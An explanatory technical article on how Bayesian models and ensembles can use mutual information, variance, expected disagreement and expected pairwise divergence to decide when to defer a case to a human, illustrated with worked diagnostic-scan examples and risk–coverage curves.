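# Mutual information, variance and expected disagreement as triggers for deferral in Bayesian models

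## What does it mean for a Bayesian model to defer when its hypotheses disagree?

A Bayesian model assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses that could explain its data. Each hypothesis gives its own prediction for a new case, and the model normally averages these predictions into one. When the predictions point in opposite directions, the average doesn't show the disagreement. The model can then defer, which means passing the case to a person or to a safe default, such as a second test, instead of making the decision itself.

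Interest in deferral comes mostly from settings where a confident mistake can do serious harm, with medical diagnosis as the usual example. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) also ties deferral to a legal duty, since Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of certain systems. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists calling in a human as one use for an estimate of what a model does not know. Because deferral is a yes-or-no decision, developers reduce the pattern of disagreement across many predictions to a single number and compare it with a threshold.

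### Hypotheses, posterior weights and the predictive mixture

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) defines a hypothesis as a mapping from every possible input to a probability distribution over the labels. If the inputs are scans of an organ that is either healthy or diseased, each hypothesis is a complete candidate model that gives a probability of disease for any scan.

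Suppose there are only three hypotheses, A, B and C, and the model gives each a prior probability of one third. When labelled scans arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observed labels, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The results are the posterior weights. If the probabilities that A, B and C assigned to the observed labels are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, the posterior weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

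| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior weight | Probability of disease, new scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.6 | 10% |
| B | 1/3 | 0.3 | 20% |
| C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 90% |

The predictive mixture is the average of the predictions, weighted by posterior weight:

p(disease) = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.21

C is a minority hypothesis, meaning one with a small posterior weight whose prediction differs from the rest. A single label can change it from the least probable hypothesis to the most probable. If a biopsy later confirms disease in this patient, Bayes' rule multiplies the three weights by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, and after rescaling they are about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43.

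Every setting of a neural network's parameters is a hypothesis, and nobody can sum over all of them. Developers instead use a small sample, often five to ten separately trained networks.

### Two kinds of 50%

Suppose the mixture puts the chance of disease at 50%. This could happen because every hypothesis gives 50%, or because half of the posterior weight lies on hypotheses that give 0% and half on hypotheses that give 100%. Learning which hypothesis is true would reveal the diagnosis in the second case, but would leave the chance of disease at 50% in the first.

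Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) compare two coins in *The Neural Testbed*. A gambler knows that the first is fair and that the second always lands on the same side, with heads and tails equally likely to be that side. For a single toss, each coin has a 50% chance of heads. For two tosses, the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of 25%, while the other gives two heads 50%, two tails 50% and the mixed sequences zero. To get as many heads as possible, the gambler should toss the second coin first, keep using it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one, a strategy that can't be worked out from the single-toss probabilities alone.

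The point does not depend on the figure of 50%. In an example from *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021), one agent believes that a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on each toss. Another assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both agents give the next toss a 1/3 chance of landing tails, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

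Statisticians call the uncertainty about the label that would remain if we knew the true hypothesis aleatoric, and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) glosses the words as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, and the one-sided coin has only epistemic uncertainty. The scan in the table has both, because we don't know which hypothesis is true, and if we were certain of A there would still be a 10% chance of disease.

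Many texts, including that of Shaker and Hüllermeier, also describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, which more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more training data can leave uncertainty unchanged even when it is not noise. In its construction, a hidden binary fact determines the label, and no amount of ordinary training data carries information about that fact, but one observation of another kind reveals it. This matters for deferral because a doctor who orders a blood test may be making such an observation.

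The definition also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a straight-line model of curved data, which keeps making errors however much data it receives. Some researchers count those errors as aleatoric, since even the best line makes them. Others object that a richer class of models would remove them. Disagreement doesn't help in such a case, because all the hypotheses can agree and still be wrong. As Aldomà and colleagues put it, disagreement reflects conflict among existing hypotheses and not ignorance about missing ones.

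Kirchhof and colleagues point out that even for the one-sided coin, the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition. It is maximal if it means disagreement between models, and close to minimal if it means the number of models still possible, because only two remain. The disagreement definition seems more useful to someone who has to act on a single case, because two remaining hypotheses with opposite diagnoses give no guidance on treatment.

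### Entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Putting numbers on these differences takes two quantities from information theory. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a distribution p spreads its probability over the labels:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the labels y

Logarithms are base 2 unless stated otherwise, so entropy is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The mixture for the scan gives one label a probability of 21%, so its entropy is −0.21 log 0.21 − 0.79 log 0.79, or about 0.74 bits.

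The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit whether every hypothesis gives 50% or the hypotheses split evenly between 0% and 100%. Wimmer and colleagues note that it is also 1 bit for a belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. The entropies of the separate hypotheses differ, however, and are 1 bit each when all of them give 50% and 0 when they give 0% or 100%. Mutual information, the most widely used disagreement score, is based on this difference.

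Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution, q, lies from another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the log of p's probability divided by q's. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, and infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence from hypothesis C to the mixture is 0.9 log (0.9/0.21) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.79), or about 1.59 bits, while the divergence from the mixture to C is about 1.91 bits.

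Osband and colleagues used this divergence to grade seven neural-network methods against a known data source. The worst method's loss was 7% above the best when the methods predicted one label at a time, and 45% above when they predicted ten labels jointly. Accurate predictions of single labels are therefore weak evidence that a method represents the disagreement between its hypotheses.

### The parts of a trigger

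A trigger consists of a score, computed for every input, and a threshold above which the model defers. A simple score for the scan would be the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that favour a different diagnosis from the one the mixture favours. If a hypothesis favours "diseased" whenever it gives disease a probability above 50%, that score is 0.1, the weight of C. The model would send the scan to a doctor if the threshold were 0.05, and report a healthy organ if it were 0.2.

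Deferral also requires deciding who takes over. If nobody does, the usual term is abstention. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) distinguishes "learning to defer", in which an expert is available, from the older "learning to reject", in which developers build the rule without access to that expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) observes that in learning to defer, the fallback is usually a human whose performance the method models explicitly. Each case can then be routed to whoever handles it better. A trigger based on disagreement between hypotheses does not model the human's performance, so it can send a doctor scans that she reads no better than the machine does. In this way it resembles a reject rule, even when a person receives the deferred cases.

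### Unanimity or weighting

The most cautious policy, the unanimity rule, is to act only if every remaining hypothesis recommends the same decision. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) applies this rule to noise-free data with an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If these hypotheses agree on a new input, the algorithm outputs their shared answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the true label and deletes every hypothesis that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses abstains at most N − 1 times.

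In their example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner must predict from the guest list whether a fight will break out. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs, and each abstention rules out at least one, so the owner abstains at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for each group of guests could take 1,024 abstentions.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the same rule for a learner with a fixed training set. If the labels are noise-free and the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the rule never errs, and no other rule with that guarantee can decide more cases. Any rule that decides an extra case must do so where two surviving hypotheses disagree, and it risks an error because either could be true. For a finite set of hypotheses, they also bound how often the rule defers. With 90 hypotheses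 and 1,000 random training examples, it can decide at least 93% of new cases, with 95% confidence.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which the points lie on two facing arcs and the classifier is a straight line. A learner that requires unanimity then always abstains, however large the finite training set. Avoiding all mistakes can also require many abstentions in smaller problems. A learner that may guess can learn a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" with at most one more mistake than there are variables, but Li and colleagues show that a learner that must never make a mistake may have to abstain exponentially many times.

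*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) fixes a numerical representation of images and considers only classifiers whose preference for a label changes at a bounded rate with distance in that representation. Each labelled image then limits what these classifiers can output for nearby images, and the method predicts only where those limits leave a single possible label. This guarantees that the classifiers agree on the label, but further conditions are needed to guarantee that it is correct.

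With noise, A, B and C all allow both labels, so no scan can eliminate any of them outright, and "still in play" needs a new definition. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives one for a program that imitates a human demonstrator. The program ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and retains each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis gives that action, and defers with the remaining probability.

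The table's three hypotheses can be read as guesses about how a senior radiologist would label the scan. With α = 0.05, all three stay in the set. The lowest probability is 10% for "diseased" (from A) and 10% for "healthy" (from C), so the program defers with the remaining 80% probability. With α = 0.2, C drops out, the lowest probability for "healthy" rises to 80%, and the chance of deferral falls to 10%. Posterior weight therefore affects only which hypotheses stay in the set. The recommended α is a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which the designer can only estimate.

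In a toy simulation, a travel agent's assistant had about half a million hypotheses about restaurant preferences and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation. The assistant consulted the agent about 487 times per run on average and never lost a client.

A posterior-weighted score instead counts every hypothesis in proportion to its weight, so a large majority can override a small minority. Which policy is better depends largely on the penalty for a mistake. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) identifies the setting of Li and colleagues as the special case in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake but finite for an abstention. When the penalty for a mistake is finite, it is hard to justify sending every scan to a doctor because of a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million. Weighting is also risky, however, because the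 outweighed hypothesis may be the true one.

### Coverage and the risk–coverage curve

Under any of these rules, a model can look accurate by deciding very few cases, so researchers report both coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model decides for itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. Lowering the threshold normally reduces coverage, and with a good score it also reduces risk.

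A risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off between risk and coverage at every threshold. Suppose a model labels ten scans, and an analyst sorts them from lowest to highest disagreement score. The model is wrong on the sixth, ninth and tenth.

| Coverage | Errors among decided scans | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
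| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

With coverage on the horizontal axis, a lower curve is better. Its right-hand end is the error rate without deferral, which is the same for every score. Ranking the scans at random would give a flat line at 30% on average. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. The area is about 0.096 for the ten scans, compared with 0.065 for the best possible ordering, which puts all three errors at the end.

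An average over all coverage levels includes many that no clinic would use, so *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Plotting conventions vary. El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis, while Shaker and Hüllermeier plot accuracy against the share of rejected cases, so a good curve rises.

The curve depends only on how a score orders the inputs, so two scores on different scales can produce the same curve. It also counts all errors equally, whatever their source. When all hypotheses give 50% for a set of scans, the model will be wrong on about half of them, but a score that measures only disagreement will rank them among the safest. This ranking makes the score's curve worse, even though the hypotheses did not disagree.

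## How do mutual information, variance and expected disagreement measure disagreement?

For the scan in the earlier example, hypotheses A, B and C have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they give disease a probability of 10%, 20% and 90%. Three common scores each combine these six numbers into one. Mutual information compares the entropy of the mixture's prediction with the average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions. Variance measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Expected disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn hypotheses lead to different decisions. All three are zero when every hypothesis gives the same prediction, but they can rank two scans differently, in which case the choice of score determines which patient a doctor sees.

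### Mutual information

Mutual information is the entropy of the predictive mixture minus the average entropy of the hypotheses:

I = H(m) − Σ wᵢ H(pᵢ), summed over the hypotheses i

Here m is the mixture, pᵢ is the prediction of hypothesis i and wᵢ is its posterior weight. For the scan, the mixture has an entropy of 0.741 bits. The predictions of A and C have entropies of 0.469 bits each and B's has 0.722 bits, so their weighted average is 0.545 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.197 bits.

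In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) treat the entropy of the mixture as the total uncertainty, with the average entropy as the aleatoric part and mutual information as the epistemic part. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that this split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. For example, if a disease depends on age, it can appear random under hypotheses that use only the image. Adding age to the input can turn some of that apparent randomness into disagreement between the hypotheses.

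Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the hypotheses to the mixture:

I = Σ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖m)

This holds because each divergence equals Σ pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y) − Σ pᵢ(y) log m(y). Averaging over the hypotheses turns the first sum into minus the average entropy. The average of pᵢ(y) is m(y), so the second term, −Σ pᵢ(y) log m(y), becomes −Σ m(y) log m(y), the entropy of the mixture.

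This form splits the score into a contribution from each hypothesis. The predictions of A, B and C diverge from the mixture by 0.062, 0.0004 and 1.591 bits. After weighting, C contributes 0.159 of the 0.197 bits, or 81%, although it has a tenth of the posterior weight. Because a divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, mutual information is zero only if all hypotheses with nonzero weight give the same prediction. With two labels, mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit.

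The third form concerns the hypotheses themselves. The entropy of the posterior weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is 1.295 bits, which measures how unsure the model is about which hypothesis is true. If a biopsy finds no disease, the weights become 0.68, 0.30 and 0.01, and their entropy falls to 0.977 bits. If it finds disease, they become 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43, and the entropy rises to 1.557 bits. The mixture gives disease a probability of 0.21, so the expected entropy after the biopsy is

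0.21 × 1.557 + 0.79 × 0.977 = 1.099 bits

The expected drop in entropy is 0.197 bits, which is the mutual information again. A single result can make the model less sure which hypothesis is true, but results never increase its uncertainty on average.

The drop is the same because the joint entropy of the hypothesis and the label does not depend on which of them comes first:

H(hypothesis) + average H(label given hypothesis) = H(label) + average H(hypothesis given label)

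Rearranging the terms shows that the expected drop in entropy about the hypothesis from learning the label equals the expected drop in entropy about the label from learning the hypothesis.

### From experimental design to BALD

Dennis Lindley introduced the expected drop in entropy in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), building on Shannon's work. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) still call it "Lindley's measure" in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*. Lindley applied it to the design of experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Deferral is a decision, so a developer who uses mutual information to trigger it is using the measure for a different purpose from the one Lindley described.

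Machine-learning researchers adopted the measure for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label. Lindley's form takes a lot of computation, because the program has to update the posterior and estimate its entropy for every candidate example and every label it might receive. With infinitely many parameters, that entropy is not well defined. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoided this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* by computing the measure as a difference between entropies of the label, which needs only the current posterior. For a yes-or-no label, each of these entropies depends on a single probability. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it picks inputs for which the mixture is uncertain but the individual hypotheses give confident predictions.

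Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other ways of choosing examples. In one artificial dataset, a block of noisy points lay on the boundary between the two classes. Choosing the points with the highest mixture entropy worked badly there because that entropy includes noise as well as disagreement. Across the classification datasets, every other method needed more labels than BALD on average to reach the same accuracy, although the closest needed a median of only 1.4 more.

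Depeweg and colleagues obtained a similar result for numerical labels. In one test, the noise varied with the input and the 750 training points clustered around three centres. Mutual information was highest between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not distinguish those regions. After 150 rounds of choosing new data, the test log-likelihood was −1.79 when points were chosen by mutual information and −1.92 when they were chosen by total entropy (higher is better). The gap was wider on a simulated control problem, at 1.18 against 0.57, and was very small on a third task, where the two quantities followed the same pattern.

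Later applications also concern the choice of training data. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) found in simulations with galaxy images that BALD reduced the number of labelled galaxies a network needed by up to 35–60%, depending on the feature. In *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*, Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) found that BALD beat random selection for networks that predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. These results show that mutual information identifies inputs whose labels improve a model. A trigger for deferral has to identify inputs on which the current model should not act, and these are not always the same inputs.

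### Variance

The variance score comes from the law of total variance. Let the label y be 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, let p be the probability of disease under a randomly drawn hypothesis, and let m now stand for the mean of p, which is the mixture's probability of disease. Then

Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

where E denotes the average over hypotheses, weighted by posterior weight. The last term is the average label noise, and Var(p) is the variance score. The law is easy to check in this case. The score is E[p²] − m² and the noise term is m − E[p²], so they add up to m(1 − m), which is the variance of a yes-or-no label with probability m. For the scan, a total of 0.166 splits into a variance score of 0.055 and average noise of 0.111.

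The variance score is therefore 33% of the total variance, and mutual information is 27% of the total entropy. Both divisions separate disagreement from noise, but on different scales, so the shares need not match. With more than two labels, each label has its own variance, and adding these variances gives a single score.

For a numerical label such as blood pressure, the variance score is the variance of the hypotheses' predicted means. Depeweg and colleagues present it as an alternative to mutual information for isolating epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't measure any other difference between the hypotheses. If two hypotheses both predict a mean of 120, but one gives a standard deviation of 2 and the other 20, the variance score is zero and the mutual information is positive. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no label, because its mean determines the whole distribution.

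### Expected disagreement

Expected disagreement looks only at the decisions that the hypotheses recommend. Two hypotheses drawn independently from the posterior recommend different decisions with probability

1 − Σ W(a)², summed over the decisions a

where W(a) is the total weight of the hypotheses that recommend a. With two possible decisions and a weight of q behind one of them, this equals 2q(1 − q). If a hypothesis recommends treatment whenever it gives disease a probability above 50%, only C does so, and the expected disagreement for the scan is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

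Expected disagreement depends on the decision rule. If treatment is cheap and safe enough to be worthwhile above 15%, B leads to treatment, as C does. The two decisions then have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and expected disagreement rises to 0.48. Mutual information and variance stay the same, because neither uses the decision rule.

This score also comes from active learning. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of models on the same noise-free data and requested the label of an input on which the votes split evenly. A label that eliminates half of the surviving hypotheses provides 1 bit of information. Finding an input that divides the hypotheses exactly in half is impractical for most models, so the method uses the committee's votes to estimate how they divide.

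They illustrated the gain with a game in which a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. With random guesses, the average error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. Guessing the midpoint of the remaining interval halves the interval each time, so ten guesses narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original length.

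*Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses the simplest committee, which has two members. For each new input, the learner draws two hypotheses at random from those consistent with the labels seen so far, and queries the label if their predictions differ. The probability of a query is exactly the expected disagreement. This method needs no calculated score or threshold, but it may treat the same input differently on two occasions.

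Freund and colleagues also showed that a learner can go wrong by always choosing the label that provides the most information. Suppose there are two hidden numbers, and each new case involves one or the other with equal probability. Halving the range of either number provides 1 bit, so a learner that only asks about one of them still gains 1 bit from each question. But its error rate never falls below a fixed level, because it learns nothing about the other number. Information about the hypothesis helps with a decision only if it concerns the part of the hypothesis that the decision depends on.

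Expected disagreement counts votes, which discard each hypothesis's confidence. Two equally weighted hypotheses that put the probability of disease at 49% and 51% have an expected disagreement of 0.5, the maximum for two decisions, although their mutual information is only 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues blamed this loss of information for the poor performance of query by committee on their dataset with the noisy block.

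### Disagreement between sampled labels

Some researchers compare labels instead of decisions. They draw two hypotheses, draw a label at random from each one's prediction and check whether the labels differ. Each label follows the mixture, so when there are two possible labels, the draws differ with probability 2m(1 − m), or 0.33 for the scan. This probability does not depend on how the hypotheses spread around m. If every hypothesis gives disease 50%, the sampled labels differ half of the time even though the hypotheses agree.

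Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, examined work that estimated the test error of neural networks from how often two separately trained networks disagree. They showed that the disagreement rate in that work's theory measures overall uncertainty, as the entropy of the mixture does, and not the epistemic part.

Subtracting the disagreement of a hypothesis with itself removes the noise. Two labels drawn from the same hypothesis differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages 0.22 for the scan. The excess is

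2m(1 − m) − E[2p(1 − p)] = 2(E[p²] − m²) = 2 Var(p)

The variance score is half of the extra disagreement that appears when the two labels come from independently drawn hypotheses instead of a single one. For the scan, the extra disagreement is 0.11 and the variance score is 0.055. If every hypothesis gives each label a probability of 0 or 1, two labels sampled from the same hypothesis always match, and disagreement between sampled labels is the same as disagreement between predicted labels.

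### Computing the scores from a sample

For neural networks, the sums run over a sample of M hypotheses. Developers can get this sample by training several networks separately, or they can do as Walmsley and colleagues did and run one network repeatedly, switching off a random half of its neurons each time. Gillis and Trappenberg note that any method that produces a sample of predictions can be used with any score computed from such a sample.

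Suppose five sampled networks give disease 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 70%. The calculation takes three steps:

- **Mutual information:** The average prediction is 24%, with an entropy of 0.795 bits. The five separate entropies average 0.583 bits, which leaves 0.212 bits.
- **Variance:** The squared distances from 24% add up to 0.287. Dividing by M − 1 = 4 gives 0.072.
- **Expected disagreement:** With a cut-off of 50%, one network recommends treatment and four do not. Of the ten possible pairs, four disagree, which gives 0.4.

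Dividing by M instead of M − 1 would give a variance of 0.057, and allowing a network to be paired with itself would give an expected disagreement of 0.32. Both are four fifths of the values in the list. The correction multiplies every score by the same factor, so it changes how many inputs exceed a given threshold but not their order. Sampled mutual information is also too low on average, by a fraction of roughly 1/M when the predictions are close together. A threshold chosen with five networks may therefore cause too many deferrals with fifty.

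### When the scores rank inputs identically

Suppose there are two labels, each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to one of them, and the hypotheses that predict the first label have total weight q. The average entropy and the average noise are then zero. Mutual information reduces to the entropy of the split, h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log (1 − q), the variance score to q(1 − q), and expected disagreement to 2q(1 − q).

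| Weight of the minority, q | Mutual information (bits) | Variance score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0099 | 0.0198 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.881 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Mutual information, variance and expected disagreement all increase as the minority grows, so they rank any set of inputs in the same order and produce the same risk–coverage curve. A developer who sets the threshold to reach a chosen coverage gets the same trigger from any of them.

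Copying a threshold from one score to another changes when the model defers. With a threshold of 0.1, mutual information triggers deferral once the minority has more than 1.3% of the weight, while expected disagreement requires more than 5.3% and variance more than 11.3%.

The equivalence does not hold in general when there are more than two labels. Suppose each hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a single diagnosis. For one patient, the weight is split evenly between two diagnoses. For another, 70% of the weight is on one diagnosis and 10% is on each of three others. Mutual information is higher for the second patient, at 1.36 bits against 1, because the weight is spread over more diagnoses. Expected disagreement is higher for the first, at 0.5 against 0.48, and the sum of the variances is equal to it in this example.

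### When the scores rank inputs differently

With noisy hypotheses, the measures can rank scans differently even when there are only two labels. In the next table, each scan has two equally weighted hypotheses, and the cut-off for treatment is 50%.

| Score | Hypotheses at 40% and 60% | Hypotheses at 1% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Variance score | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
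| Expected disagreement | 0.5 | 0 |

Mutual information is almost twice as high for the scan with hypotheses at 1% and 15% as for the scan with hypotheses at 40% and 60%. Variance is about twice as high for the second scan, and only that scan has positive expected disagreement. A clinic that can refer only one of the two patients to a doctor would pick a different patient depending on which score it used. Lowering the cut-off to 10% would make expected disagreement positive only for the first scan, because its two hypotheses would then lead to different decisions, while those at 40% and 60% would both lead to treatment.

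Mutual information is higher for the scan with hypotheses at 1% and 15% than for the scan with hypotheses at 40% and 60%, because a positive biopsy would be much more informative. For the first scan, disease is 15 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so a positive biopsy would raise the weight of the 15% hypothesis from 50% to 94%. For the second, the ratio is only 1.5, and the same result would raise the weight of the 60% hypothesis from 50% to 60%. The first scan has only an 8% chance of a positive biopsy, but the larger change in weights more than makes up for that.

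A Taylor expansion expresses this as a formula. Around the mean m, the entropy h(p) of a yes-or-no label is approximately

h(p) ≈ h(m) + h′(m)(p − m) − (p − m)² / (2m(1 − m))

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaging over the hypotheses removes the middle term, since p − m averages to zero, and turns the squared distance into the variance. Mutual information is h(m) minus the average of h(p), so

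I ≈ Var(p) / (2m(1 − m)) nats

The reversal comes from the divisor, where m(1 − m) is 0.25 for the scan with a mean of 50% and 0.074 for the scan with a mean of 8%. A given variance therefore counts 3.4 times as much for the second scan, which more than offsets that scan's variance being half as large. The formula gives 0.029 bits for the hypotheses at 40% and 60%, which matches the exact value, and 0.048 bits for those at 1% and 15%, somewhat below the exact 0.057.

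In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) derive the general version, in which mutual information is approximately half the sum, over the labels, of each label's variance divided by its mean probability. They regard the division as a correction, because a label with mean probability m has a variance of at most m(1 − m). For a disease with a mean probability of 1%, the variance stays below 0.01 however strongly the hypotheses disagree. Dividing by the mean raises the limit to 1 − m, which keeps rare diseases comparable with common ones. Each term in the sum is one label's contribution, and Toure and Stephens use these terms to defer on dangerous labels in particular.

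Whether the correction's extra weight near 0 and 1 is useful depends on how much harm false positives and false negatives do. The difference between a 1% and a 15% chance of disease matters greatly if the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, but hardly at all if nobody would treat below 50%.

The approximation works well when the predictions lie close together and poorly when a small minority lies far from the rest. For the scan with hypotheses A, B and C, it gives 0.239 bits, 21% above the exact value of 0.197. Adding the next term of the expansion gives a less accurate result, 0.076 bits. To detect this problem, Toure and Stephens use the ratio of the third-order term to the second-order term, with 0.3 as their practical limit. For the probability of disease in this scan, the ratio is 0.93. A single hypothesis whose prediction lies far from the others is a natural reason to defer,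 so computing mutual information exactly is safer than inferring it from the variance.

### Numerical labels

The contrast between the scores is sharper for numerical labels, because the amount of noise can differ freely from one input to the next. Suppose every hypothesis predicts a Gaussian distribution with the same noise variance s², and the predicted means themselves follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v across the posterior. The variance score is v. The mixture is a Gaussian with variance v + s². Since a Gaussian with variance V has entropy ½ log (2πeV), the mutual information is

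I = ½ log (2πe(v + s²)) − ½ log (2πes²) = ½ log (1 + v/s²)

Mutual information therefore depends only on the ratio of disagreement to noise. An input with v = 1 and s² = 1 has mutual information of 0.5 bits, while one with v = 4 and s² = 16 has only 0.16 bits, even though its variance score is four times as high. If the predictions are drug doses and harm grows with the square of the error, the input with the larger variance is more dangerous, whatever the noise.

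If the noise is the same for every input, the reversal disappears. *Some Properties of Expected Information Gain* (2026) derives the same formula for Gaussian processes, models whose predictions are all jointly Gaussian. It concludes that with fixed noise, the most informative input is the one with the largest predictive variance.

Variance also depends on the units of the predictions. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 but leaves mutual information unchanged. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) note in *Regression Prior Networks* that variance scores change with the scale of the predictions, which matters for tasks such as estimating distances in photographs of both small rooms and long streets. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root of the variance to avoid squared units, but the standard deviation still grows with the scale.

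Variance is easy to compute, but entropy can be difficult. When each network in a sample predicts a Gaussian, their combined prediction is a mixture with several peaks, and its entropy has no simple formula. Depeweg and colleagues estimated it by drawing many outcomes and measuring the distances between neighbouring ones. They recommend this method for labels with few dimensions, but it becomes difficult with many.

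### Expected pairwise divergence

Malinin and colleagues point to a substitute that does have a formula for such networks. Expected pairwise divergence leaves out the mixture and compares the hypotheses directly with each other:

K = Σ wᵢ wⱼ D(pᵢ‖pⱼ), summed over all pairs i, j

For Gaussian predictions with equal noise, the divergence between two hypotheses is the squared difference of their means divided by 2s². The squared difference averages 2v, so K is v/s² nats. K and mutual information both depend only on this ratio of disagreement to noise and increase with it, so they order inputs the same way in this model.

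In general, expected pairwise divergence is the sum of mutual information and a second quantity, reverse mutual information, which is the average divergence from the mixture to the hypotheses:

K = Σ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖m) + Σ wⱼ D(m‖pⱼ)

The proof uses the mixture m to split the logarithm into two parts, log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = log (pᵢ/m) + log (m/pⱼ). Averaging the first part gives mutual information. In the second part, pᵢ appears only as a weight, and averaging over i replaces it with m, which gives reverse mutual information. For the scan with A, B and C, the sum is 0.197 + 0.237 = 0.434 bits. Neither average can be negative, so expected pairwise divergence is never smaller than mutual information.

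Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argued that this score should replace mutual information. They define epistemic uncertainty as the mismatch between a chosen model's prediction and the true model's. Mutual information measures the distance to the mixture, which in effect treats the mixture as the true model. But the mixture may match none of the hypotheses. In the scan example, it gives disease a probability of 21%, and none of A, B and C gives that figure. Since any of the hypotheses could be the true one, Schweighofer and colleagues proposed comparing each with all the others and weighting every comparison by the posterior.

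In their argument against mutual information, Schweighofer and colleagues treat the second distribution in the divergence as the truth. In mutual information, that distribution is the mixture, m. The divergence D(pᵢ‖m) also has a standard reading as the extra logarithmic loss from forecasting m when outcomes actually follow pᵢ. On that reading, mutual information already allows for each hypothesis being true. Expected pairwise divergence is then the extra loss from forecasting with a single hypothesis drawn at random. For a model that reports the mixture, as most Bayesian models do, their argument is not a strong reason to abandon mutual information.

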